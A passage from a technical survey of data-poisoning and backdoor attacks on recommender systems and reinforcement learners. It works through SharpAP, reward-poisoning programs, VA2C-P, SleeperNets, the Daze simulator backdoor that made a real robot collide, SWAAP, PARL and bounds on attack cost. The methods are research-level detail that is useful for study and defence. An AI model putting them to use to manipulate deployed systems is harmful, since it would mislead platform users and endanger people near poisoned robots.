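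The target's popularity also affects how well the attack works. For places in the less popular half, the hit rate on matrix factorisation rose from 0.05% to 1.8%, a much larger multiple than for popular places but an increase covering fewer people. Tang and colleagues concluded that obscure items are harder to promote. Huang, Mu and colleagues found the opposite on their small film dataset, where unpopular films went from no hits to 2.1% and ended with a higher hit rate than randomly chosen films. Each fake rating moves an obscure item further, but the item usually starts far from the top of users' lists.

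Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, argue that attackers have relied too much on attacks transferring from a surrogate model to other recommenders. They ran RevAdv, an attack by Tang and colleagues, on the MovieLens-1M film dataset, adding fake accounts equal to 1% of the real ones. The top-10 hit rate rose by 32% on the surrogate, a form of matrix factorisation called WRMF, but by only 16% on BPR, 22% on LightGCN and 18% on SGL. BPR learns which of two items a user prefers, while LightGCN and SGL spread information along a network of users and items. These are relative rises, so a 32% rise would take a hit rate from 3% to about 4%.

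Their remedy, SharpAP, designs the fake users for a model slightly different from the surrogate. In each round, the program trains the surrogate on the real and fake data to get parameters θ\*. It then moves the parameters a short distance ε in the direction that most increases the attacker's loss J, and improves the fake data against this shifted model. The bilevel problem becomes a three-level one, in which training minimises the training loss, the shift maximises J, and the choice of fake data minimises J. The extra level needs only one more gradient calculation per round.

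Xie and colleagues support the method with a bound. If the victim's parameters θᵥ lie within ε of θ\*, then

J(θᵥ) ≤ J(θ\*) + ε‖∇J(θ\*)‖ + Lε²/2

where L limits how fast the gradient of J can change. An ordinary attack reduces only the first term on the right. SharpAP also reduces the second, which is large when a small change of parameters would ruin the attack.

The condition that the victim lies so close to the surrogate is hard to justify. Rotating every user's and item's list by the same angle leaves all the products u·v unchanged, so two training runs can make identical predictions from parameters that are far apart. A victim with a different design may not even have the same number of parameters. The shift may instead help simply because it stops the fake data from becoming fitted to one exact set of parameters. MetaPoison's 24 surrogate networks served the same purpose for images.

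The experiments are therefore the better evidence for SharpAP. Each cell below gives the percentage of real users who had at least one of five target items in their top 20, first without an attack, then with RevAdv alone, then with RevAdv and SharpAP combined. SimGCL is another network-based recommender.

| Victim | MovieLens-1M | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same as surrogate) | 6.1 → 7.4 → 7.8 | 1.2 → 1.4 → 1.4 |
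| BPR | 2.9 → 3.3 → 4.3 | 1.5 → 1.6 → 1.9 |
| LightGCN | 4.2 → 4.9 → 6.4 | 1.0 → 1.7 → 2.1 |
| SGL | 1.7 → 2.0 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 1.6 → 1.9 |
| SimGCL | 1.5 → 2.0 → 2.3 | 1.1 → 1.4 → 1.6 |

SharpAP strengthened the attack against every victim, usually more when the victim differed from the surrogate. On MovieLens-1M, it raised RevAdv's hit rate by about 30% on BPR and 5% on WRMF. On Gowalla, plain RevAdv raised hits by about 13% on its own surrogate and by about two-thirds on LightGCN and SGL, which does not fit the claim that attacks weaken when they transfer. Together with the results of Tang and colleagues on similar-item recommenders, this suggests that some victims are easier to poison than the surrogate. A more sophisticated surrogate does not always help. When Xie and colleagues used LightGCN to design RevAdv's fake users, the attack grew stronger against LightGCN but weaker against WRMF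 and BPR.

The absolute effects are also small. On MovieLens-1M, SharpAP's 60 fake accounts put a target item in front of about 100 more WRMF users. On a dataset of Amazon book reviews with 52,643 users and 91,599 books, about 526 fake accounts raised the hit rate on WRMF from 0.16% to 0.19%, which is about 17 more people. On Yelp, Fang and colleagues had reached more than 2,500 people with 58 accounts.

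Differences in the data and targets account for some of this gap, and the training loss probably does too. The recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked learned only from recorded ratings. WRMF also treats every missing click as weak evidence that the user isn't interested, so missing clicks from thousands of people who have never heard of a book help make its recommendations harder to change.

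### Fake visits and real platforms

Some sites recommend items that people often view together. A fake co-visitation attack exploits this by having fake visitors open the target item's page along with another item's page. Suppose a popular kettle's page recommends the two products that share the most visitors with the kettle, and those products share 400 and 300 visitors with it. An attacker whose toaster shares none needs 301 fake joint visits to displace the second product. Only 11 might be enough on an obscure kettle's page, but fewer shoppers would see the recommendation.

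The attacker therefore has to divide a limited number of fake visits among many pages. Xie and colleagues describe an attack that does this by linear programming, a standard method for allocating limited resources. It needs no surrogate network or gradients, because the recommender only counts joint visits. In their tests the attack had little effect, raising WRMF's top-20 hit rate on MovieLens-1M from 6.1% to 6.4%. But they didn't test it on a recommender that counts joint visits, the type it was designed for, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work on one.

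People have manipulated real platforms. Van Roy and Yan report that in 2002 someone manipulated Amazon's recommender so that it recommended a sex manual for gay men to people who viewed a well-known evangelist's spiritual guide. They note that the motive may not have been commercial. Lam and Riedl report that by 2004 Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice, and some eBay users were buying good feedback to improve their reputations. These cases show that outsiders can get false data into a working system, but the reports give no hit rates and the cases involve no optimised profiles.

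Huang, Mu and colleagues also cite another team's successful tests on YouTube, Amazon and Google, which used forged web requests to add false entries to real users' histories. This changes a trained recommender's input about one person, so it is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

All the optimised attacks above ran offline. The researchers took a fixed dataset, added all the fake users at once, trained the victim and counted hits. They often first removed users and items with little activity. Tang and colleagues, for example, dropped Gowalla users with fewer than 15 check-ins. A live site has new users and items every day, may remove accounts that look fake, and can make each account costly to open.

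Offline tests also leave out how people respond to the recommendations. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which users moved their own ratings towards the predictions a recommender showed them, even when someone had manipulated those predictions. Real users could therefore add to a false rating's effect, but they might equally cancel it by giving low ratings to items that disappoint them. If a site trains its recommender by reinforcement learning, the recommender also learns from these reactions.

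An attacker on a live site could also open an ordinary account, look at what the site recommends to it, and adjust the fake profiles accordingly. None of these experiments allowed the attacker to do this.

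## What changes when the learner gathers its own data?

A false reward may change how a reinforcement learner behaves, and therefore which data it collects next, whereas a fake rating stays in a recommender's table whatever the recommender learns from it. Bootstrapping also makes the reinforcement learner's targets change during training, and many algorithms discard old data. Each of these differences breaks an assumption behind the cancellation argument, sometimes to the attacker's disadvantage.

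### How a false reward spreads

Suppose a learner moves from state A to B to C, where the game ends. Only C gives a reward, of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The correct value estimates are 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A. If an attacker adds d to every reward at C, the estimates end up wrong by d at C, 0.9d at B and 0.81d at A, even though every record from A and B is genuine.

A single false reward moves through the chain over time. Let the learner replace each estimate with its latest target as it leaves the state, and let the attacker falsify only the reward in the first game. These are the errors after each game:

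| Game | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | d |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9d | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81d | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the third game, only the estimate for A is wrong, and the attacker has done nothing for two games. An engineer who searched the latest records would not find the cause. With a smaller learning rate, the error spreads over more games but still moves back towards the start.

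Now suppose the learner can choose at A either to go on to B or to leave the game with a reward of 0.75. Going on is better, since it is worth 0.81. If d is −0.2, the estimate for going on drops to 0.648 after the third game, and the learner starts to leave. Unless it explores, it then collects no more records of going on, so the error stays. If d is +0.2, the learner keeps going on, and the error disappears in the fourth game. An attacker with little time may therefore do more lasting damage by making a good option look bad than by making a bad one look good.

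How long a poisoned record matters also depends on the algorithm. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how value-based methods such as Q-learning train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The learner can draw the same poisoned record from the buffer many times. Policy-gradient methods usually discard records from earlier policies, because those records no longer show how well the current policy does. A poisoned record then directly affects only one round of updates, and it affects later rounds only through the policy it helped to produce.

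### Datasets that someone else collected

Most of the usual analysis still applies when the learner trains on a fixed set of records, as a hospital might with past treatments. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that first builds a model of the task by counting how often each action led from one state to another and averaging the recorded rewards. It then computes the best policy for that model.

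The attacker has the whole dataset, knows how the learner works, and can change any reward but nothing else. The aim is to make the learner adopt a chosen policy π† with the smallest total change to the rewards. This is a bilevel problem, which Ma and colleagues rewrote as follows:

minimise the size of (r − r⁰), subject to

R(s, a) = average of the poisoned rewards recorded for action a in state s

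Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a

Here r⁰ is the original rewards, r is the poisoned ones, and P is the estimated probability of moving from one state to another. The last line makes the attacker's chosen action better than every alternative by a margin ε. This also removes the main difficulty of bootstrapping. The second line would normally contain a maximum over actions, but the attacker already knows which action must be best and can use that action in place of the maximum. All the constraints are then linear, so standard software can find the optimal attack, whereas gradient ascent on a planted point can stop at a poor local solution.

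Ma and colleagues proved that the attacker can always succeed, for example by setting every reward for the target policy's actions to (1 − γ)ε and every other reward to −γε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9, so even limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 would not prevent the attack. A similar limit on labels prevented the attack in the example with nine honest labels, where the attacker controlled only one label in ten. Here the attacker can change every reward, and the budget is the total amount of change.

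In the team's smallest example, a learner in either of two states earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other state. With γ = 0.9, always staying is worth 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wanted the learner to move every time, with moving worth at least 1 more than staying. The smallest change to the rewards that achieved this lowered both rewards for staying to 0 and raised both rewards for moving to 1. Its size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, was 2.

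An attacker can estimate this cost without solving the problem. Let Δ be the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best alternative in the clean estimates, plus the margin. For T records, with at least m for each action in each state, the cost lies between

½(1 − γ)Δ√m and ½(1 + γ)Δ√T

In the example, Δ is 2, m is 1 and T is 4, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. They are far apart because a change in reward may or may not build up over later steps.

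Larger tests showed how bootstrapping can let an attack succeed with small changes to the rewards. In one maze, the learner lost 10 points for entering a grey square and 1 for a white one, and the best route to the goal avoided the grey squares. The attacker wanted the learner to take a shorter route through two of them. The smallest change that achieved this had a size of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards measured the same way. Most of the changes made the attacker's route more rewarding or the original one less so.

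When Ma and colleagues instead minimised the plain sum of the changes, the attack altered only one reward in the dataset. It added 3.27 to the reward for "go up" at the goal, where the learner stayed forever and could collect the bonus at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repeated bonus would be worth about 33 on arrival. A longer route delays the bonus and so reduces its value, which made the short route worth taking despite its two losses of 10.

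The team also attacked a simulated vehicle, whose controller learned from 400 recorded steps how the vehicle moved and what it should avoid. Poisoning the rewards changed the point to which the controller learned to drive. The overall size of the change was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, and a version of the attack that minimised the sum of the sizes of the individual changes altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. This controller can learn only certain policies, so the attacker had to choose a target from among them.

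These are small problems. The mazes had one record for each action in each state, and the learners solved for their policies exactly. Neural networks that learn from fixed datasets are also vulnerable. *CS-GBA* (2026) plants a backdoor in such networks by poisoning at most 5% of the records, half the share an earlier attack used. It gives the poisoned records a reward around the dataset's 75th percentile, which is high but within the normal range.

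### Poisoning a learner while it acts

Sun and colleagues formulate the ideal attack on a learner that is still gathering data as a bilevel optimization problem over the current batch and all later ones. The attacker may poison at most C of the K batches and change each of those by at most ε. Solving this problem in advance requires knowing how the environment will respond, because each later batch depends on the policy that the earlier poisoning produced.

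In Sun and colleagues' method, VA2C-P, the attacker makes two simpler decisions. The attacker first works out the most damaging change to the current batch, looking only one update ahead, and then decides whether the batch is worth poisoning by simulating the learner's update with and without the poison and comparing the resulting policies. With 20 attacks and 100 batches remaining, for example, the attacker poisons a batch if the difference between the two policies ranks in the top fifth of those seen so far. Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest change to the batch that would shift the policy by a given amount. The attacker looks for updates where this radius is small.

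To find the most damaging change, the attacker has to predict how much reward the poisoned policy would get. The learner's own value estimates are unreliable for this because they come partly from poisoned data. The attacker sees each batch before changing it, so it trains a separate value network on the unaltered version. It then weights the recorded actions by how likely the poisoned policy would be to take them, relative to the policy that took them. This lets the attacker estimate the reward without running new episodes.

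For a simple policy-gradient learner, the attacker can use the sum of directions from REINFORCE to calculate how a reward changes the parameters. PPO, a popular method that limits how far each update moves the policy, has no such simple formula, so the attacker changes one reward slightly, simulates the update, and repeats this for every reward in the batch. Each trial takes only one update, whereas an attacker on an image classifier would need a full training run for each pixel.

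Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on four policy-gradient algorithms and five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot walk. It lowered the learner's reward more than random poisoning did, and in almost all cases more than the same attack at randomly chosen times. These results support both the way the method alters data and the way it chooses when to attack. An attacker who could alter states, actions and rewards did better by picking the most vulnerable of the three for each batch than by always changing the same one.

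VA2C-P could also make learners adopt a policy chosen by the attacker. In the pole and lunar-landing tasks, it made them go right nearly regardless of the state. An older method, which altered each state just enough to make the desired action the most likely, mostly failed. Policy-gradient learners choose actions at random according to their probabilities, so if the desired action has a probability of 0.51, they still choose a different action 49% of the time.

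Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, wanted a learner that played well except in one chosen situation. They adapted gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues had used on image classifiers, to attack PPO agents learning the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. The attacker changed some of the screen images that the agents learned from, but not the rewards or the agents' choices of action.

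For each batch, the attacker computes the gradient that would make the agent more likely to take a chosen action in the target state, then adjusts the pixels to align the training gradient with it as closely as possible. In Breakout, which has four actions, changing each colour value by at most 1 out of 255 was enough to induce any of the four without making the agents play worse.

Seaquest was harder. It has 18 actions, and at the target state clean agents chose "move up and right while firing" 72% of the time. The attacker altered 25% of the data. The table gives the average probability of the attacker's action at the target state and the average score over whole games. Clean agents scored 1,696.

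| Attacker's action | Probability, changes up to 1 | Score | Probability, changes up to 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 1,126 | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 951 | 66% | 858 |
| Up and right | 76% | 1,979 | 88% | 2,139 |
| Down and left | 79% | 927 | 85% | 842 |

In three of the four cases, the stronger attack cut the agents' scores by about half, so anyone who knew how well a clean agent should play would probably notice. The exception involved an action close to the one clean agents preferred. Image classifiers usually lose little accuracy under this kind of attack. A reinforcement learner is probably more fragile because a worse policy also collects worse data.

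Foley and colleagues also planted a backdoor triggered by a pattern of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. When they altered 5% of the Breakout data, agents that saw the lines took the attacker's action with a probability of at least 97%. The poisoning only slightly worsened the agents' play when the lines were absent.

In the original attack on image classifiers, the attacker made the poison once, using a single trained network, and victims trained from new random parameters still learned the wrong label. Against PPO, the attacker has to make new poison throughout training, because the agent discards old records and because the gradient the attacker wants to match changes with the agent's parameters. Foley and colleagues therefore gave their attacker access to those parameters at every stage.

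Without that access, the attack failed. Foley and colleagues designed poison on one Breakout agent and used it on another, altering all of the training data by up to 8 per colour value, but the second agent never chose the desired action. They suspected that the attack failed because the agents had started from different parameters and were at different stages of training. The agents' choices probably make them differ more, since agents that play differently gather different data. Designing the poison on many agents at once, as MetaPoison does with image networks, might help, but the team had not tried it.

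### Stopping a false reward from spreading

Unlike attackers who want a false reward to spread, backdoor attackers need to contain its effect. They want the learner to take a certain action when a trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. Early attacks added the trigger to some states and gave a fixed bonus there for the target action and an equal penalty for any other.

Suppose the target action earns a bonus of 1 and ends the game, while another action earns −1 and leads to a state worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target action is worth 1 and the other is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the learner ignores the bonus. A bigger bonus can cause a different failure, because the learner may take a slow route to pass through more states that give the bonus. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that for some tasks no fixed bonus, however large, achieves both of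 the attacker's aims.

Their attack adjusts the false reward to cancel the future. In a state with the trigger, the learner receives

r = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. A bootstrapping learner then adds γV(s′) to form its target, and the two terms cancel. In the example, the false reward is 1 for the target action and −9 for the other, so their total values are 1 and 0.

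The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier, so that the triggered state seems worth the same as the ordinary one. Suppose the attacker puts a trigger in state B of the chain, where the target action makes B worth 1 instead of 0.9. The estimate for A would then rise from 0.81 to 0.9, but lowering the reward at A by 0.09 keeps it at 0.81.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy for the poisoned task is also the best policy for the clean task and always takes the target action when the trigger is present. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the values exactly and that training finds the best policy. In practice, the attacker waits until an episode ends, estimates the values from the rewards that followed each state, and then alters the stored records.

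The experiments covered six tasks, including driving, robot navigation and trading bitcoin. SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in all of them, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. A version of the best-known earlier attack succeeded between 57% and 99.8% of the time. Stopping the poisoning whenever SleeperNets' success rate reached 100% reduced the share of poisoned states to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in bitcoin trading.

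Some of this advantage comes from waiting until the episode ends. In one driving task, researchers tested SleeperNets without the term that cancels future value in the triggered state. With 0.5% of states poisoned and a bonus of 20, it still succeeded almost every time, while the earlier attack reached a 57% success rate with a bonus of 40.

The share of poisoned states is tiny, but it understates the size of the attack because the false rewards can be very large. A reward of −9 would stand out in a game whose rewards never exceed 1 in magnitude. According to *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), SleeperNets has no guarantee of success when the false rewards must stay within the task's normal range. The paper's own attack restores the guarantee by also manipulating actions.

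### Poisoning what follows an action

An attacker can also change what happens after an action without changing the rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) considered a malicious developer who releases a simulator for training robots. Many simulators only receive actions and return the next state, and the user's own program computes the rewards, so the developer can't see or change them.

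Their attack, Daze, occasionally shows the learner a trigger. If the learner then takes the target action, the simulator carries out what the learner would normally have done. If it takes any other action, the simulator executes random actions for the next several steps, whatever the learner chooses. Random behaviour does badly in nearly every useful task, so the learner learns to obey the trigger from unaltered rewards. The team proved that the attack works as long as no best policy includes acting at random. They also transferred a backdoor to a real wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision at an intersection when it saw the trigger.

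Daze works because the learner gathers its own data. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset can't punish a learner for its choices, because the learner makes none during training.

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and choose actions by testing them in that model. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked such agents when their owners updated the world model with new data. The models had already trained on a million clean records. The attacker changed the recorded next state in 10% of the 5,000 new records used for the update.

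The attack, called SWAAP, has two stages. The attacker first searches for a world model that would make the agent plan badly while still predicting fairly accurately. The search needs the gradient of the return with respect to the world model's parameters, which is the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)) ∇log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This has the same form as REINFORCE, with the probability of the next state in place of the probability of the action. In the second stage, the attacker uses gradient matching to alter the recorded next states so that ordinary training moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. An extra term keeps each false next state about as far from the true one as the clean model's prediction is.

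The damage varied widely. The return of a simulated running dog fell from 637 to 478, and that of a walking humanoid from 868 to 775. When the team replaced the victims' world models with the harmful ones, the returns dropped to 270 and 307, so the poisoned data caused only part of the damage that the attacker had found to be possible. The search for a harmful model clearly helped with the dog, but it did not help in a task where a robot arm pushes an object. There, SWAAP reduced the return from 1,784 to 1,641, while a version that used random changes instead of the search reduced it to 1,476.

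Hu and colleagues chose settings that made the poison hard to detect, and looser settings did more harm. With the main settings, a detector that looked for unusual prediction errors in the arm's data did hardly better than chance. The attacker knew the victim's starting parameters, though the team had some early success without them. The update data were also fixed before training began, so, unlike in the attack on PPO, gradient matching didn't have to make new poison at every step.

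### States or rewards?

Changing a reward affects the gradient differently from changing a state. Suppose a Q-learner has one action, the game ends after one step, and the learner predicts a reward of w·s in state s, with w = (1, 1). In the state (1, 0), the true reward of 1 matches the prediction, so the gradient is zero. A false reward of 2 gives the gradient (1 − 2) · (1, 0) = (−1, 0), which changes only the first weight. If the attacker instead changes the recorded state to (1, 1), the prediction becomes 2 and the gradient is (2 − 1) · (1, 1) = (1, 1), which changes both weights.

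An attacker who falsifies rewards controls the size of the learner's updates, but the states the learner visits determine which directions those updates can take. In the datasets of Ma and colleagues, every action appeared in every state, so the available directions covered everything the learner could know, and false rewards alone were enough for the attack. A learner that gathers its own data may never visit the states that would give the attacker the directions it needs. An attacker who changes states can create new directions, but only those that a feasible observation produces.

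A false state can also enter two updates, as the current state for one step and as the next state for the step before. As the next state, it changes the target through bootstrapping. An attacker who alters only one of the two copies leaves a mismatch that a careful defender could find. When Hu and colleagues changed both copies consistently in 5% of the records, the walking humanoid's return fell to 784.

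The timing of the attack also matters. If the attacker changes a state before the learner sees it, the learner may choose a different action and gather different data from then on. If the attacker changes only the stored record of the state after the learner has acted, only the update changes. A false reward always arrives after the action, so it can affect behaviour only through learning.

The system determines which of these an attacker can reach. A robot's owner usually computes the rewards in private, but an outsider might put a printed pattern where the robot's camera will see it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that such an attacker controls only part of what the robot observes and leaves its other readings unaltered. The study tests printable triggers designed for this situation on a real wheeled robot.

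Recommenders are probably the easiest target for outsiders, because users supply both the states and the rewards. *PARL* (2024) describes an attack on recommenders that learn by reinforcement learning, in which fake users' histories raise one item's rank while keeping the ranks of other items the same. Choosing the items for these histories is an integer programming problem, as hard to solve exactly as choosing the clicks in an attack on ordinary recommenders. Because the recommender learns from sequences, the order of the items also matters, so PARL rearranges each fake history to resemble a real user's. The attack worked on three real datasets and was harder to detect than earlier attacks.

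The attacks in this section need very different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch policy poisoning | Stored rewards | The whole dataset and the learner's method |
| VA2C-P | States, actions or rewards | Each batch before the update, and the learner's algorithm |
| Gradient matching on Atari | Stored screen images | Each batch and the learner's current parameters |
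| SleeperNets | Stored states and rewards | Access to the training machine after each episode |
| Daze | Appearance of states, and which actions take effect | Control of the simulator |
| SWAAP | Recorded next states | The update data and, in the main tests, the starting parameters |
| PARL | Fake users' histories | The ability to add fake users |

Only PARL resembles what an ordinary outsider could do, though a malicious simulator could reach many victims through a single download. Access to the rewards may not be enough for an attack, because how hard it is to change them depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies this dependence. If the rewards come from a model trained on people's judgements, an attacker may be able to influence them by supplying some of those judgements.

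## When can rewards not be poisoned cheaply?

Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker who can rewrite every reward in a fixed dataset can make the learner adopt a policy the attacker chooses. If the learner keeps gathering data, the attacker has to keep changing rewards, so it matters how fast the cost grows. Researchers usually define the attack cost as the total change to the rewards, the sum of |false reward − true reward| over all steps of all episodes. An attack is cheap if its cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T, so that the average cost per episode falls towards zero.

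### Why good learners are cheap to attack

Suppose each episode consists of one choice between two actions. The attacker wants the learner to take the target action, which earns 0.4, while the other action earns 0.8. The attacker could raise the target's reward above 0.8. The learner would then take the target action in almost every episode, and the attacker would have to add at least 0.4 each time, or about 4,000 over 10,000 episodes. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that any attack that works by changing the target's rewards has this problem.

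The attacker can change the rewards less in total by leaving the target action's reward alone and reporting 0 whenever the learner takes the other action. The learner then sees 0.4 for the target action and 0 for the other, so it soon stops trying the other action. The sooner it stops, the less the attacker has to change. How soon it stops depends on its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T. Under the false rewards, each choice of the other action adds 0.4 to the regret. If the regret after T episodes is at most √T, the learner makes that choice at most 250 times in 10,000 episodes and 2,500 times in a million. Each false report changes the reward by 0.8, so the total change is at most 200 in the first case and 2,000 in the second, and the limit on the average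 change per episode falls from 0.02 to 0.002.

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to longer tasks. The attacker leaves the rewards that the target policy earns unchanged and looks for the smallest change to the other rewards that makes this policy best.

The attacker also has to see the learner's choice before changing the reward. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, contrast such an attacker with one who must alter the rewards of all the actions before the learner chooses. Some algorithms keep their regret low against the second kind of attacker as long as the total change grows more slowly than T.

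### When actions share parameters

The attack needs only a few false rewards because the learner estimates the two actions separately. Suppose instead that the learner has a single parameter θ and predicts each action's reward as θ times a known number, the action's feature. The target's feature is 0.5 and the other action's is 1, so θ = 0.8 gives the correct rewards of 0.4 and 0.8. If the attacker leaves the target's reward at 0.4, fitting it requires 0.5θ = 0.4, so θ must be 0.8 and the learner must predict 0.8 for the other action. A few false zeros lower θ for a while, but the target's true rewards raise it again.

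To make the target look better, the attacker would need a negative θ. This requires turning the target's own reward negative in most episodes, a change of more than 0.4 each time. If the system doesn't accept negative rewards, the attack is impossible.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to tasks with many states and steps. It studies linear Markov decision processes, in which each state-action pair has a known list of d features, φ(s, a). The reward at step h is φ(s, a)·θₕ, where θₕ is a weight vector, and the probability of moving to each next state is also linear in the features. A tabular Markov decision process is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

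For a target policy π†, the attacker looks for false parameters θ† that solve

maximise ε, subject to

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a

φ(s, π†(s))·θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ

‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

where Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards. The inequality between the Q† values and the equality apply at every step h, in every state that the target policy can reach at that step.

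The inequality makes the target action better than every alternative by a margin ε, called the gap. The equality leaves the target action's rewards unchanged, so the attacker alters no rewards while the learner takes that action. The limit on the length of θ† keeps the false rewards to a reasonable size. The problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve when there are finitely many states and actions.

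According to the theorem, a cheap attack exists against every no-regret learner if and only if the largest possible gap is positive. In the one-parameter example, the gap is −0.4. With separate parameters and no negative rewards, the attacker can lower the other action's reward to 0, which makes the gap 0.4.

### The proof in both directions

If the gap is positive, the attacker reports the rewards given by θ† whenever the learner departs from the target policy. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary task in which the target policy is best, and each departure adds at least ε to its regret. The learner therefore departs at most regret/ε times. The attacker changes the reward by a bounded amount each time, so the total change grows more slowly than T.

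To prove the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that resists every cheap attack when the gap is negative. They use a version of LSVI-UCB, which estimates values by regression on all past data and adds a bonus for actions whose values are uncertain. Suppose a cheap attack succeeded. The learner would take the target actions in nearly all episodes, and the false rewards, being small in total, would barely change averages over so many records. Its estimates for the target actions would therefore approach the correct values, first at the last step of the episode and then at each earlier one.

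The learner would still have to rank the target actions highest. Its estimates would then describe false rewards that leave the target's rewards unchanged and make the target at least as good as every alternative. These rewards would solve the program with a gap of zero or more, which contradicts the assumption. A gap of exactly zero needs a separate argument, which uses the requirement that the attacker make the target strictly better.

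The paper calls this learner "vanilla", but the proof replaces the original algorithm's constant penalty on large parameters with one that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, to keep the estimates within the length limit. The proven bound on the regret is then of order T^(3/4).

The paper calls a problem without a positive gap "intrinsically robust". At least one learner is guaranteed to resist cheap attacks on such a problem, but others may not. In the one-parameter example, a learner that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each action would end up with averages of 0.4 and 0, and the cheap attack would succeed. The protection comes from both the environment and a learner that uses its structure.

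To solve the program, the attacker must know the environment. The same paper also describes an attacker who starts without this knowledge. For about √T episodes, this attacker changes rewards to steer the learner towards the target policy and records the true rewards, then uses them to design penalties for every other action. The attack cost is of order T^(3/4) if the learner is of a particular optimistic type and several other conditions hold. If the attacker's test fails, the environment may still be vulnerable to another attack.

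### Bandits

A bandit problem is a reinforcement learning problem with one step per episode and no states, only a set of options. For bandits, the program reduces to one that Wang and colleagues had already found. In their example, three options have features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true parameters are (1, 1), so the rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to choose the option with features (0, 1). Leaving that option's reward at 1 fixes the second parameter at 1. If the first parameter is α, the other two options appear to have rewards of 2 + α and 2 − α. At least one of these is 2 or more, whatever α is, which exceeds the target's reward of 1, so no attack can succeed with only small total changes to the rewards.

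Without the option (−1, 2), the attacker could set α to −2 and make (1, 2) seem worthless. Adding an option therefore made the problem safe, but only for that target. An attacker who wants (−1, 2) can use the parameters (−0.5, 0.25), which keep its reward at 1 and lower the other two to 0.25 and 0. A developer would have to check every policy that an attacker might want.

If the options share no parameters, the attacker can always succeed as long as there is room to lower the other rewards. Wang and colleagues cite earlier attacks of this kind whose cost grows only with the logarithm of T. There is no room when the target already earns about the lowest reward allowed. *Beyond Reward Suppression* analyses this situation for a bandit algorithm that starts from a log of past records, to which the attacker adds false ones. According to *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), the number of false records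 needed is about

Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ²

where ρ is how far the attacker lifts the target above the minimum, R is the range of rewards, σ measures their noise and K is the number of options. Tρ/R counts the records that lift the target, and the rest push the other options down. With the best choice of ρ, the total grows roughly as T^(2/3). The attack is still cheap by the definition, but it costs far more than one that only lowers rewards.

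### Tables of states and actions

When episodes have more than one step, an attack can be impossible even with separate parameters. Rangi and colleagues give an example that amounts to two rooms and two steps. Staying earns 0.25 in room 1 and 0.6 in room 2, and switching rooms earns 1. The attacker wants the learner always to stay but can only use false rewards between 0 and 1.

From room 1, staying twice earns 0.5. The attacker can cut the switching reward to 0, but the learner can then stay in room 2 and earn 0.6. The attacker leaves that reward alone because it wants the learner to stay there. Switching therefore earns 0.1 more than staying, so the gap is −0.1.

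This result depends on some episodes starting in room 2. If they all started in room 1, an obedient learner would never visit room 2, and the attacker could lower the rewards there too with little poisoning. The result also depends on the range of rewards. A false reward of −1 for switching would make the attack work. The program's limit on parameter length would allow that reward, so the gap of −0.1 assumes the stricter limit on the reward range.

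Rangi and colleagues prove that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker who doesn't know the environment can impose any policy on any learner with regret of order √T, using total manipulation of about √T. When rewards are bounded between 0 and 1, the attacker can do the same if it can also change actions. Whenever the learner chooses an action that differs from the target policy's, the attacker secretly carries out the target action and reports a reward of 0.

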